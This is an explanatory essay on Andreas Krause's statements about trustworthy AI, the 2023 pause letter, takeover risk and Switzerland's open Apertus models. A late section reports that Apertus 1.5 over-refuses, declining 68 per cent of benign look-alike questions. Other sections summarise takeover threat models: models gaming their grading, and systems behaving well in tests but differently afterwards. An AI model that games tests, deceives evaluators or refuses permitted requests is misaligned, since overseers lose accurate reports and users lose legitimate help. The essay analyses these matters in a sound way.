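# Andreas Krause's public statements on AI risk, trustworthiness and Swiss AI policy

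## Who Andreas Krause is and what he means by trustworthy AI

Andreas Krause is a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, where he leads the Learning & Adaptive Systems group. The group works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, and especially on programs that make decisions under uncertainty. Krause studied in Munich, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2008, taught at Caltech and moved to Zurich in 2011, according to Sciena's *Mastermind of active machine learning*, a portrait written when he won the 2021 Rössler Prize, ETH's largest research award. He was the founding chairman of the ETH AI Center, an interdisciplinary research centre that opened in October 2020. Globe's *Vertrauen* (2025), an issue of the university's magazine about trust, still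 described him as the centre's head.

Krause also helps to steer the Swiss AI Initiative, a programme led by ETH and its sister institute EPFL in Lausanne to build open AI models on the Alps supercomputer. In 2026, the initiative's *Organization* page listed him as a voting member for the ETH AI Center on the steering committee, which sets strategy and allocates resources. ELLIS (2023), a European network of machine-learning researchers, described him as director of its Zurich unit when the United Nations appointed him to its High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. The UN body finished its work with a final report in September 2024. Krause is also a former academic co-director of the Swiss Data Science Center, which now lists him among its alumni. In July 2026, the website of LatticeFlow, an ETH spin-off whose software checks whether companies' AI models work reliably, listed him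 as co-founder and scientific advisor.

Two of these roles give Krause a possible interest in what he says. LatticeFlow sells the kind of testing that his account of trustworthy AI calls for. *LatticeFlow*, a notice from the Sofia research institute INSAIT, reports a $12 million funding round and customers that include Siemens and the US Army. Krause also praises openness while sitting on the committee that directs money and computing time to open models. Neither role counts against his arguments, and his technical work on safety guarantees goes back to at least 2018, before the AI Center existed. But both roles are relevant when he makes claims about testing or openness without giving evidence.

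### His own words and other people's

Krause's views reach the public through three kinds of text. The first is first-person sources in which he alone speaks, such as an interview, a lecture abstract or a sentence quoted by a press office. The second is a joint interview from 2023, ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, in which Krause and Alexander Ilic, the executive director of the ETH AI Center, answered questions about the open letter that asked for a pause in AI training. Krause gave six of the answers and Ilic four. The third is institutional statements that name Krause, or a body to which he belongs, without quoting him.

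Readers can easily credit Krause with things he did not say. Krause called for shaping AI "according to European values" in a 2021 interview, but the same call in a 2023 interview came from Ilic. The prize portrait of 2021 reports that Krause considers it essential for learning algorithms to be "reliable, explainable and traceable". In his own interview that year he was more lenient, saying that nobody needs to understand exactly how a system reached its decision. Institutional statements can also be out of date. The World Economic Forum's *Scaling trustworthy AI* (2026) still listed Krause as a member of the UN body sixteen months after that body's final report. The report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), is also a poor guide to his opinions because it represents a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in full.

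The small remaining record consists of one long interview from 2021, his six answers from 2023, two lecture abstracts and a few sentences quoted in articles from ETH, ELLIS and LatticeFlow. Nearly everything he has said in public about what makes AI trustworthy comes from the 2021 interview.

### The account in the 2021 interview

Sciena's *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration* is an interview on the occasion of the Rössler Prize, in which the interviewer rarely challenges Krause. He starts from the demanding standard that AI should be as reliable and manageable as conventional software. Conventional software has many bugs, but a programmer can usually trace a fault to the line that caused it. A learned system has no such line, because its behaviour depends jointly on millions of numbers set during training.

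Krause first raises the difficulty that people can judge trustworthiness only "in context of specific applications". Problems in medicine do not translate directly into law or insurance, so a developer has to know what an application requires before building a trustworthy system for it.

The required level of reliability then rises with the stakes. A film recommendation that someone dislikes does little harm, but a mistake by an autonomous vehicle or a system that supports medical decisions can injure someone. Krause says such uses need much safer and more reliable methods. He gives no figures, and he does not say how high the standard should be in a hospital or who should set it.

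Krause accepts that systems will make mistakes. He wants developers to analyse what kinds of mistake occur and reduce them, and above all to keep learning algorithms from behaving in unexpected ways. In his example, a sticker on a road sign is sometimes enough to make a car's image recognition fail, although it would not confuse any human driver. "Unexpected" here means unexpected to people. There is good reason to care about the kind of error as well as the number, though Krause does not make this argument himself. Suppose a human driver misreads ten signs in ten thousand and a machine misreads only two, both with stickers on them. The machine has the better record, but anyone can put a sticker on a sign on purpose, so an error rate measured on ordinary roads gives little idea of what happens when somebody wants the car to fail. Other drivers also cannot prepare for an error they would never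 imagine.

He takes a middle position on explanation. He observes that people do not know which neurobiological factors drove their decisions, yet can give reasons for them transparently, and he thinks machine learning should find ways to mimic that ability. With the road sign, for instance, one could try to find out whether the model had relied on the background or marginal features instead of the sign's relevant properties. He still held this view four years later, when he said in Globe that explaining an AI model completely is as hard as understanding human decisions completely in neurobiological terms, and that people trust one another anyway.

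The same issue of the magazine describes a check much like the one he proposed. Julia Vogt, who leads ETH's Medical Data Science group, built a system that estimates from ultrasound images how severely a newborn suffers from pulmonary hypertension, a serious heart condition. It produces maps that colour the regions of the heart it based its diagnosis on, so a doctor can see at a glance whether those regions are clinically relevant. Vogt asks for more than Krause does, though. She says models used in medicine must be transparent, interpretable and explainable to win trust.

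The comparison with human beings is the weakest part of Krause's case. People often give reasons that they made up after the decision, and an AI system trained to produce plausible reasons could do the same. Trust in a doctor also rests on examinations, professional rules and the possibility of a lawsuit, not only on what the doctor says. Margarita Boenig-Liptsin, ETH's professor of ethics, technology and society, comes close to this point in Globe when she describes trustworthiness as a property of the whole social and technical setting in which a technology operates. Krause's comparison shows that complete understanding is too much to ask, but it doesn't show how anyone would check that the reasons a machine gives are the real ones.

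In the interview, Krause says that ethical questions cannot have purely technical answers, and that a computer scientist cannot decide alone how to build a system that makes fair decisions in general. A simple example, which is not Krause's, shows why. Suppose two groups of 100 people each apply for loans, and 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A lender who could predict this perfectly and lent to everyone who would repay would approve 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second. To approve 50 in each, the lender would have to reject ten people who would repay and approve ten who would not. Both policies could be called fair, and calculating the trade-offs does not settle which one to choose.

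### Four properties that come apart

Krause uses several terms that are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistently a system does what its application requires, without unexpected errors. Robustness is narrower and concerns how the system performs when its input changes in ways that should not matter, for example because of a sticker, snow or bad light. Explainability is whether the system, or someone using it, can give reasons for a result that another person can follow and check. Fairness concerns how the system treats different people.

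A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A sign recogniser may be highly reliable on the roads where engineers tested it but have no robustness against stickers. A lender's rule of refusing everyone from certain postcodes is perfectly explainable but probably unfair. In *Preprint about the trustworthiness landscape in machine learning*, Rolli (2025) announced a guide that distinguishes more than 17 concepts and explains how they connect and conflict. Krause mentions no conflicts between the properties in the 2021 interview, but the loan example plainly contains one, because equal approval rates reduce the lender's accuracy.

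Krause mentions some of these properties again when he discusses "European values". He argues that Europe can shape AI according to its values only if it takes a leading technological role. Asked what those values are, he says they mean reflecting on how technology affects the economy and an open society, and gives the protection of privacy as an example. He adds that reliability, fairness and transparency also matter because they affect acceptance, inclusion and trust. A researcher in Canada or Japan would accept most of this list. In ELLIS's *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020), he also made a commercial argument, calling widespread acceptance of AI "a key competitive advantage".

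### Safe exploration: reliability as mathematics

Krause's research defines one part of this account precisely. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and observing how well they turn out. This is harmless in a computer game, but a drone learning this way may crash, and at the start nobody knows exactly which actions will cause a crash. Safe exploration aims to learn by trial while avoiding, with high probability, any action that breaks a safety limit.

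In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krause (2018) described two approaches. In the model-free approach, the program looks for the setting with the highest reward without knowing the reward or the safety constraint in advance. It learns about both from noisy experiments and must never choose an unsafe action, even while learning. In the model-based approach, the program learns how the system moves and must then guarantee that the plan it derives from this knowledge keeps the system stable. Krause gave a similar talk two years later. According to the abstract, which Stojic (2020) published in *Safe and efficient exploration in reinforcement learning*, the plan must be checked for safety.

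The core of the model-free method is a rule about caution. For every setting *x* that it has not tried, the program computes a predicted safety value μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which measures how uncertain the prediction is. If *h* is the safety limit and the program demands a margin of two standard deviations, it may try *x* only if

μ(*x*) − 2σ(*x*) > *h*.

Suppose the limit is 0.5. A setting with a predicted value of 0.8 and a deviation of 0.1 has a cautious estimate of 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the program may try it. A second setting has a higher predicted value, 0.9, but its deviation is 0.25. Its cautious estimate is 0.9 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.4, so the program must not try it yet. If the two settings are similar, data from trying the first also reduce the uncertainty about the second. Once the second setting's deviation falls below 0.2, with the prediction unchanged, the program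 may try it too, so the drone can start cautiously and use a wider range of settings as it collects data.

With a margin of two standard deviations, the true value lies below the cautious estimate about 2.3 per cent of the time if prediction errors follow a bell curve. That may be acceptable for one trial, but over a hundred independent trials, each with its cautious estimate right at the limit, the chance of at least one violation would be about 90 per cent. Proofs that cover a whole series of trials therefore use a wider margin, which grows as the trials go on.

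In both abstracts Krause says that the methods are safe and complete "under some regularity conditions". For the standard form of the model-free method, the conditions are roughly these:

- Safety is a number that someone can measure after each trial, with limited noise.
- Similar settings have similar safety values, and the program's assumptions about how fast the values can change are correct.
- The program starts with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
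- The system does not change during learning, as a drone does when a rotor wears out.

"Complete", too, means only that the program converges to the best setting it can reach through settings it can certify as safe. It will never find a better setting that can be reached only through unsafe ones.

Within those limits, the method has been applied in practice. The Swiss Data Science Center's *Andreas Krause* page lists a 2022 paper he co-wrote on tuning particle accelerators under safety constraints. An accelerator suits the method well because it has settings to adjust, instruments that measure the result and limits that engineers can write down. This closely matches the 2021 interview, with the application determining the limit and the stakes determining how wide the margin should be. The formula can include explanation and fairness only if somebody first turns them into a measurable quantity,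 a step that Krause says computer scientists cannot take alone.

The sticker remains a problem because the rule depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty, and in robustness failures a system is often both wrong and confident. If a program predicts 0.9 with a deviation of 0.05 and the true value is 0.3, the rule allows the setting.

### A model without a single application

Krause gave the 2021 interview before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. He spoke of algorithms that are useful for specialised tasks, and the rule that trust depends on the application is easy to apply to such systems. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model may recommend a film and answer a question about a child's medicine, and its developer does not know in advance which requests will come.

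Safe exploration does not carry over easily either. No instrument measures the safety of each answer, and similar inputs, such as "Is 50 milligrams safe?" and "Is 500 milligrams safe?", can require opposite answers.

One way to keep Krause's rule is to apply it to products. A hospital could test the system it builds on a language model for discharge letters, and a law firm could test its own, without anyone certifying the model itself. Ilic comes closest to this in the interviews when he says in ETH News that testing procedures and certification must be pursued in the context of specific applications. Testing by product works fairly well where one organisation controls the use, but badly for an open-ended assistant, whose users choose a new application with every question. It also makes each buyer look separately for faults that all the products inherit from the same model.

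Krause came closest to explaining what he means by trustworthy AI in 2025. He said in Globe that AI researchers cannot force trust, but can create transparency by disclosing the data they used and explaining how they develop their models. This transparency is a property of the model, regardless of how people later use it. It lets outsiders look for bias or gaps, though a fully documented model may still be unreliable.

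The magazine also describes his research on estimating uncertainty, which aims to help models better recognise gaps in their knowledge and people more easily spot hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A 2025 preprint he co-authored on confidence estimation belongs to the same line of work. Estimating uncertainty looks like the more promising way to extend the 2021 account. A model that reported its confidence accurately could serve many applications, each with its own threshold for what is good enough, much as in the rule for the drone. An answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right is good enough for choosing a film but not for setting a child's dose of medicine.

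Krause does not draw that connection in Globe, and it would cover only part of the problem. Confidence that an answer is true does not show whether it is fair or whether someone will use it to do harm. He also has not said in these interviews how much evidence a developer should have before releasing a model for which nobody has yet chosen a use.

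## Which AI risks Krause takes seriously, and the case against a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols under outside audit, while other AI research continued.

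When ETH News asked Krause whether a measure as drastic as a pause was necessary, he doubted anyone could enforce it, because huge commercial and strategic interests drive the development of these models. He also found it hard to say what exactly a pause should restrict without distorting competition and endangering innovation in how people apply AI. He said nobody could prevent developers from continuing covertly after a moratorium was declared. Work that had been largely open would then become inaccessible, and outsiders could hardly examine the data behind the models or the resulting bias and flaws.

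These points all concern feasibility and side effects, and Krause does not say whether a pause would be a good idea if it worked. Ilic is the one who answers with a flat "No" in the interview. He argues that researchers need to study language models more because the models raise big questions about trustworthiness, reliability and interpretability. This is a weak objection, since the letter called for that research on existing systems. Ilic also wanted researchers to keep training new language models, but the pause would have allowed a university to train one below GPT-4's level.

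### Enforcing a halt

Krause was right about the commercial interests. Six months later, no company had paused. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept technology executives from halting their work, and that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

The Future of Life Institute drew a different conclusion from the same pressure. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote that they believed the laboratories would like a pause but might feel forced to compete, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure.

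A simple example, which comes from neither side, shows how both could be right. Suppose two laboratories each value a joint pause at 3 and a race at 2. A laboratory that trains alone gets 4, and the one that stopped gets 1. Each does better by training, whatever the other does, although both prefer the joint pause to the race. Now suppose a government catches a laboratory that breaks the pause with probability *p* and fines it *F*. Breaking the pause gains the laboratory 1 and costs it *pF* on average, so both stop if

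*pF* > 1.

Any fine above 2 is enough if the government catches half of all violations, but the fine must exceed 10 if it catches only one in ten. Commercial interests therefore explain why a voluntary pause fails, but they don't show that a compulsory one would. No government imposed a moratorium on training, so the letter's fallback remains untested. Krause's case against a compulsory pause depends much more on his claim about covert training, because secrecy lowers *p*, the chance of catching a violation.

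The letter called for a verifiable pause and oversight of large pools of computing power, but it did not describe how inspectors would verify compliance. A month later, in *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?*, a debate with Tegmark, the Berlin think tank SNV was still asking how Europe could turn the "abstract idea" of a pause into practical policy. But the Future of Life Institute pointed out that only a very small pool of developers could train such models. Training them requires data centres with thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are difficult to hide. Krause's "nobody could prevent" is too strong for the largest training runs, but reasonable for smaller ones and for countries that refuse inspectors.

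Advocates of international agreements have since put their hopes in hardware verification, which uses the chips themselves to help show what a data centre is doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, wants such verification. In a podcast that Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he described a future that depends partly on it, along with international coordination and democratic decisions about the values of advanced AI. He gave humanity roughly a 25 to 30 per cent chance of reaching that future.

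### Deciding what to restrict

The institute proposed to pause training runs that exceed a set amount of computation, which it would use as a proxy for a system's power. This partly resolves Krause's doubt about what a pause would restrict. A common estimate of the computation in a run is 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training text. A model with 100 billion values and 2 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the limit were 10²⁵, the developer would know before starting that this run could go ahead. A hospital or start-up that adapts an existing model typically uses far less computation, so a threshold would not affect most of the applied innovation that Krause wanted to protect.

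The proxy gets worse as algorithms improve. If a better algorithm needs only a fifth of the computation, a system that once took 3 × 10²⁵ operations takes 6 × 10²⁴ and falls below the same limit. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that the laboratories should stop their work on algorithms "right now". That demand goes further than the 2023 letter, and Krause's objection has more force against it. An inspector can count chips, but an improvement to an algorithm may be a few lines of code, and the same mathematics may be used in a medical model and a dangerous one.

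Krause did not say whom a pause would favour. A freeze at GPT-4's level would have held back OpenAI, which already had GPT-4, while letting its rivals catch up. Rules that stay in place for years could instead favour OpenAI. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, based on interviews with the AI safety researcher David Krueger, includes the familiar objection that heavy regulation lets politically connected firms concentrate power.

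The Future of Life Institute responded to a related worry, that other countries would catch up during a pause, by saying that six months was too short for that. But it also admitted that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months. Its response would not have applied to a pause that lasted until those measures were ready.

### Secrecy without a pause

The argument about transparency works only if a pause is enforced well enough to deter open violations but not well enough to find secret training. If companies could openly ignore the pause, they would have no reason to hide their training, and if inspectors could see into every large data centre, companies could not hide much. Krause may have expected a partly enforced pause of this kind, though he does not say so.

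The loss of transparency that Krause feared from a pause happened at the frontier without one, and the commercial interests he named are enough to explain it. He told ETH News that there were already signs of development becoming less transparent. In the same month as the letter, OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 but withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. In late 2026, the strongest models still come from companies that publish neither the weights nor the full training data.

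This means that rejecting a pause was not enough to preserve openness. It does not refute Krause's argument, because a badly enforced pause might have made matters worse. It is harder to judge whether AI development as a whole has become more closed, since other developers, including ETH, have released open models.

### Misinformation and "science fiction"

Krause's reasons for opposing a pause also depend on which dangers he considers real. He distinguished between the dangers raised in the Future of Life Institute's letter, which asked whether people should automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood information channels with propaganda.

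Krause agreed that propaganda was a real risk. He said people could use generative models to produce ever more realistic text and images for misinformation campaigns, though researchers were working on ways to recognise such material. He was calmer about jobs. He said AI would permanently change the professional world, but that it is always harder to imagine which occupations will emerge than which ones machines might take over. Ilic compared the fear to earlier fears about industrialisation and expected that people who can work with AI would replace those who cannot.

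Krause dismissed "our world being taken over by machines" as science fiction. When an interviewer asked in the same question about people losing their jobs and about machines one day automating people away, he answered that it annoyed him when no one distinguished science fiction from serious risks such as misinformation. Mixing the two, he said, made it difficult to have an informed discussion of the actual risks.

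He had been milder in the 2021 interview with Sciena. When the interviewer quoted Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot get rid of the spirits he summoned, Krause said that science fiction and Hollywood films had helped make AI a source of dreams and nightmares. As a researcher, he was "more concerned" about people using current technologies blindly or abusing them, and about the consequences of unreliability and discrimination. That ranking leaves room for a smaller worry about loss of control, which the phrase "science fiction" nearly rules out.

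His complaint about the debate has some merit, since a question that combines job losses with a machine takeover is hard to answer well. But Krause gives no evidence that concern about takeover draws attention away from misinformation. In reply to similar criticism, the Future of Life Institute said that the two kinds of concern are not mutually exclusive, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for action against misleading claims about AI. Its pause letter also called for watermarking systems that help people tell real material from synthetic, a measure against the risk that Krause takes seriously.

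The boundary between the two kinds of risk is less clear than he suggests. In 2021 he wanted above all to prevent learning algorithms from behaving unexpectedly. He said that developers do adapt an algorithm after discovering a mistake, but that they must first understand the problem. This assumes that they notice the mistake and can still change the system. Researchers who worry about loss of control are concerned with unreliable systems for which one of those assumptions fails, for example because a system behaves well during tests and differently afterwards. Such a system would need a goal its developers did not intend and enough ability to get around their corrections, but it would not need to hate people, as in a film.

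### The judgements in late 2026

Takeover may have seemed remote to Krause in 2021 partly because of how limited he thought AI was, though he did not make the connection himself. He told Sciena that only humans could generalise knowledge across domains and quickly solve very different kinds of complex problems, and that AI research was "very far away" from this.

The practical ability that Krause described as distant arrived within about five years. By March 2023, the Future of Life Institute was describing AI systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". In late 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, work on mathematical problems that had been open for decades and act as an agent on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One can still argue that people learn a new skill from fewer examples or, as Krause separately did, that machines do not "understand"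 what they do.

His remark about science fiction is harder to test. A takeover would require that AI systems be highly capable, that their goals conflict with what people want, and that people fail to stop them. Progress in general ability makes the first condition more plausible but provides little evidence about the other two.

Christiano addressed all three in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private person trying to stop the US military. Christiano sees a high risk of this within three years and thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he worries that training rewards models for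 high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

Constantin reports that Christiano puts the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent. At that yearly rate, the risk over three years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. These figures rest on personal judgement, since there are no earlier takeovers from which to calculate a rate, and another expert could reasonably give a much lower number. But Christiano describes a mechanism that researchers can look for in present systems, and gaming a test is a fault by Krause's own standard of reliability. Whether or not Christiano's conclusion is right, calling his argument "science fiction" is no longer an adequate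 answer in 2026.

Krause does not appear to have spoken publicly about loss of control since 2023. His author page at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is weak evidence of a link to people who study this risk, because it gives only his name, title and ETH affiliation, with no publications or news. Tan (2024), in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, does not name him among the speakers at a FAR.AI meeting with 129 participants, and FAR.AI's *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024) does not list him on the programme committee. In January 2026, he moderated a session in Davos with Yoshua Bengio, who had helped with the pause letter, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AI House Davos 2026* (2026). These sources do not show whether he would still say what he said in 2023.

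### Russell and the burden of proof

Other prominent European researchers also did not join the public warnings of 2023. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford signed neither the pause letter nor the May statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It is hard to infer a reason from a missing signature, since someone may reject the risk, accept it but dislike the remedy, or not sign letters at all.

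Stuart Russell, a British researcher at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, disagrees with Krause on the danger and the remedy. The Decoder listed him among the letter's signatories, and the Future of Life Institute had consulted him on the text. Tan reports that at the Vienna workshop in July 2024, Russell argued that adding safety to existing AI systems is like trying to tame an alien technology. He wanted engineers to design systems to be safe from the outset, with formal guarantees, as they do in aviation and nuclear power.

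Russell repeated the warning at a conference in Munich in January 2026. Bomke (2026), in *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, introduces him as a technology optimist who now gives warnings. In the German interview in Handelsblatt (2026), he said that if people build systems more powerful than themselves that they cannot control, they will lose any say over their own existence, as chimpanzees have with humans. He denied that a recent letter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at almost any task, was a call for a ban. He said it meant only that AGI should wait until scientists are convinced that it is safe and the public broadly accepts it.

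The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its open letters, sets almost the same conditions and does call for a "prohibition" until both are met. This would bar a company from training such a system now, and Krause's questions about enforcement and covert work apply to it even more than to a six-month pause.

Russell also concedes part of Krause's point about definitions. He told Handelsblatt that companies should have to prove their systems safe and beneficial, but that it is difficult to define what "safe" means for AI. Krause sees such difficulty as a reason against a halt, because nobody can say precisely what to restrict, but Russell sees it as a reason to wait until someone can say what a developer would have to prove.

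Krause's research on safe exploration is closer to Russell's position here than his interviews are. If the caution he builds into a learning drone were applied to training frontier models, it would favour waiting while uncertainty about safety is large. Krause has not made that argument, and he could object that his method needs a measurable safety value and a known safe starting point, and that nobody has either for an AI takeover. But without them, his method also cannot show that continuing to train these models is safe.

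## Open models and Switzerland's role in building them

In 2023, Krause worried that companies would keep language models closed to outsiders. ETH and EPFL have since built their own models openly. Krause has helped steer that work, but his colleagues have made most of the public arguments for it.

### From openness to trust

The argument is roughly that outsiders can look for bias and flaws in a model only if they know what data it was trained on, that companies will not disclose that data, and that public institutions should therefore train models themselves and publish how they did it.

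Krause made the claim about data in ETH News, while arguing against a pause. Neither he nor Ilic says outright that companies will never disclose their data. Ilic did say that nobody can force commercial providers to collect data from different cultures or to consider the backgrounds of the people who rate a model's answers. He expected large companies to concentrate on the biggest markets and languages. That is a separate reason for a public model, and it would hold even if every company published its data.

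Ilic wanted researchers to train new language models transparently instead of only auditing existing ones. The ETH Board's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2023) announced the Swiss AI Initiative. In it, EPFL's provost Jan Hesthaven said that "everyone must be able to understand how the models were trained". Christian Wolfrum, ETH's vice president for research, said that science should not leave the field to a few multinational corporations.

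Krause told ETH News only that the ETH AI Center's own research "is open and transparent". His earlier remark to Sciena about European technological leadership is consistent with this but does not mention public language models. His roles tie him more closely to open models than his statements do. He sits on the initiative's steering committee and is listed as an advisor on both technical reports about Apertus, its language model.

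The claim about data is too strong. In *Apertus 1.5*, the newer of those reports, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) measured bias and toxicity in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 as well as in their own models, although neither company has published its full training data. Anyone can find flaws in a model by asking it questions, but outsiders need the data to trace where a flaw came from, or to check whether a model did well on a test because its developers had trained it on the answers.

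Apertus 1.5 occasionally names another company as its maker, particularly in less common languages. Xu and colleagues checked the data from later training stages but found nothing that gave the model another provider's identity. They suspect the cause is text written by other AI models, which could have entered the data through web pages or published reasoning examples, but they have not confirmed this.

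### What "open" means

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and training recipe. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) gives Llama and Qwen as examples of open-weight models, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Apertus as examples of the more open kind.

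The difference hardly matters to many users, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own servers, adapt it and examine its internal workings. But a newspaper that wants to know whether Alibaba trained Qwen on its articles has no list to check, while it can look up the data used to train Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that researchers especially need to know exactly what data went into a model.

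Xu and colleagues add "open values" to the definition. They publish a charter of principles for the model's behaviour, so a user who disagrees with one can see what to change and retrain the model. Users of most other models can observe how the model behaves but can't check what its developers intended.

### Ten million hours on Alps

The Swiss AI Initiative planned to use ten million GPU hours on the Alps supercomputer in its first 12 months. GPUs are the chips that do most AI training. According to ITPro's *Swiss supercomputer Alps comes online, aimed at complex AI development*, Alps has 10,752 Nvidia superchips. Running all of them for a year (8,760 hours) would supply about 94 million GPU hours, so the initiative planned to use roughly a tenth of the finished machine's annual capacity.

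When the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) unveiled its Alps supercomputer in September 2024, Krause said it "makes it possible to train complex AI models for important applications". His examples were medicine and climate research, which fits his view that trust depends on the application. He did not mention a national language model or digital sovereignty, a country's ability to use and shape digital technology without depending on a few foreign suppliers. Wolfrum had made sovereignty a main reason for the initiative.

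ETH and EPFL founded the Swiss National AI Institute to run the initiative, with Ilic as one of its two executive co-directors. The ETH Board, which oversees both universities, allocated the initiative 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. That is five million a year, before contributions from the universities and outside funders. ITPro put the expected electricity bill for Alps alone at 15 to 21 million francs a year. The institute's researchers promise to open-source their models only "whenever possible", which is weaker than what the Apertus team has done.

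### How the team built Apertus

ETH, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus, Latin for "open", in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). English makes up around 90 per cent of Llama's data, according to Martin Jaggi, an EPFL professor who co-leads the Apertus project.

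The most unusual part of the recipe is that it applies website owners' objections retroactively. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers not to collect its pages. The team read these files in January 2025 and applied them to older collections of web pages as well. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, for example, the team also removed articles collected from its site in 2019. A writer who does not control the website cannot opt out this way, and a copy of the article on another site may remain.

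The team used the Goldfish objective to keep the model from reproducing its training text word for word. This objective leaves some tokens out of the training loss, so the model is never trained to predict a passage in full. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages the model had been trained on 128 times.

Apertus was trained on text from 1,811 languages but is not fluent in all of them. Christian Winkler, a professor in Nuremberg who specialises in language processing, describes his tests of the first version in *Apertus tested*. The model translated a paragraph into Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, quite well but failed to understand a short question in Romansh. In Ladin, a related language, it repeated itself at length. It also miscounted the letter "e" in "strawberry", finding two instead of one. In October 2026, the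 Romansh umbrella organisation said that translation into Romansh had improved markedly, partly thanks to the organisation's own translation system, according to *Lia Rumantscha*, an article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com.

### How well it performs

The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 after training the existing models further, the small one on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion. The new models accept images and audio as well as text, have an optional reasoning mode and can take in four times as much text at once. Xu and colleagues compared the large model with other open models, but not with the closed models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The scores are percentages, measured with the reasoning mode off.

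| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
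| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

The new version is much better than the old one and follows instructions about as well as its rivals. On a four-choice test of advanced science, it does little better than guessing, which would score about 25 per cent. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 have fewer than half as many parameters but beat it on every measure in the table. They even answer questions about Switzerland better, which weakens the argument that the country needs its own model to serve local needs. The small Apertus model does better against its rivals and follows instructions better than even the similarly sized Qwen.

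Teo and others attribute part of the gap to openness, because a team that publishes its data cannot use some of the material that other developers use. The table supports this only in part, since OLMo 3.1 is also fully open and less than half the size of Apertus, yet scores well above it in mathematics and programming. The strict opt-out rules and the attention to many languages may explain some of the difference, but these scores cannot separate the causes.

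The results are mixed on the kind of reliability that Krause emphasises. The large model now declines to answer 88 per cent of questions about invented people or things, up from 62 per cent. But it gives false answers to 60 per cent of short factual questions about real subjects, up from 54 per cent. The team's safety training also made the model overcautious. Its refusals rose from 3 to 68 per cent on a set of questions that only resemble harmful ones, though some of those questions do deserve a refusal.

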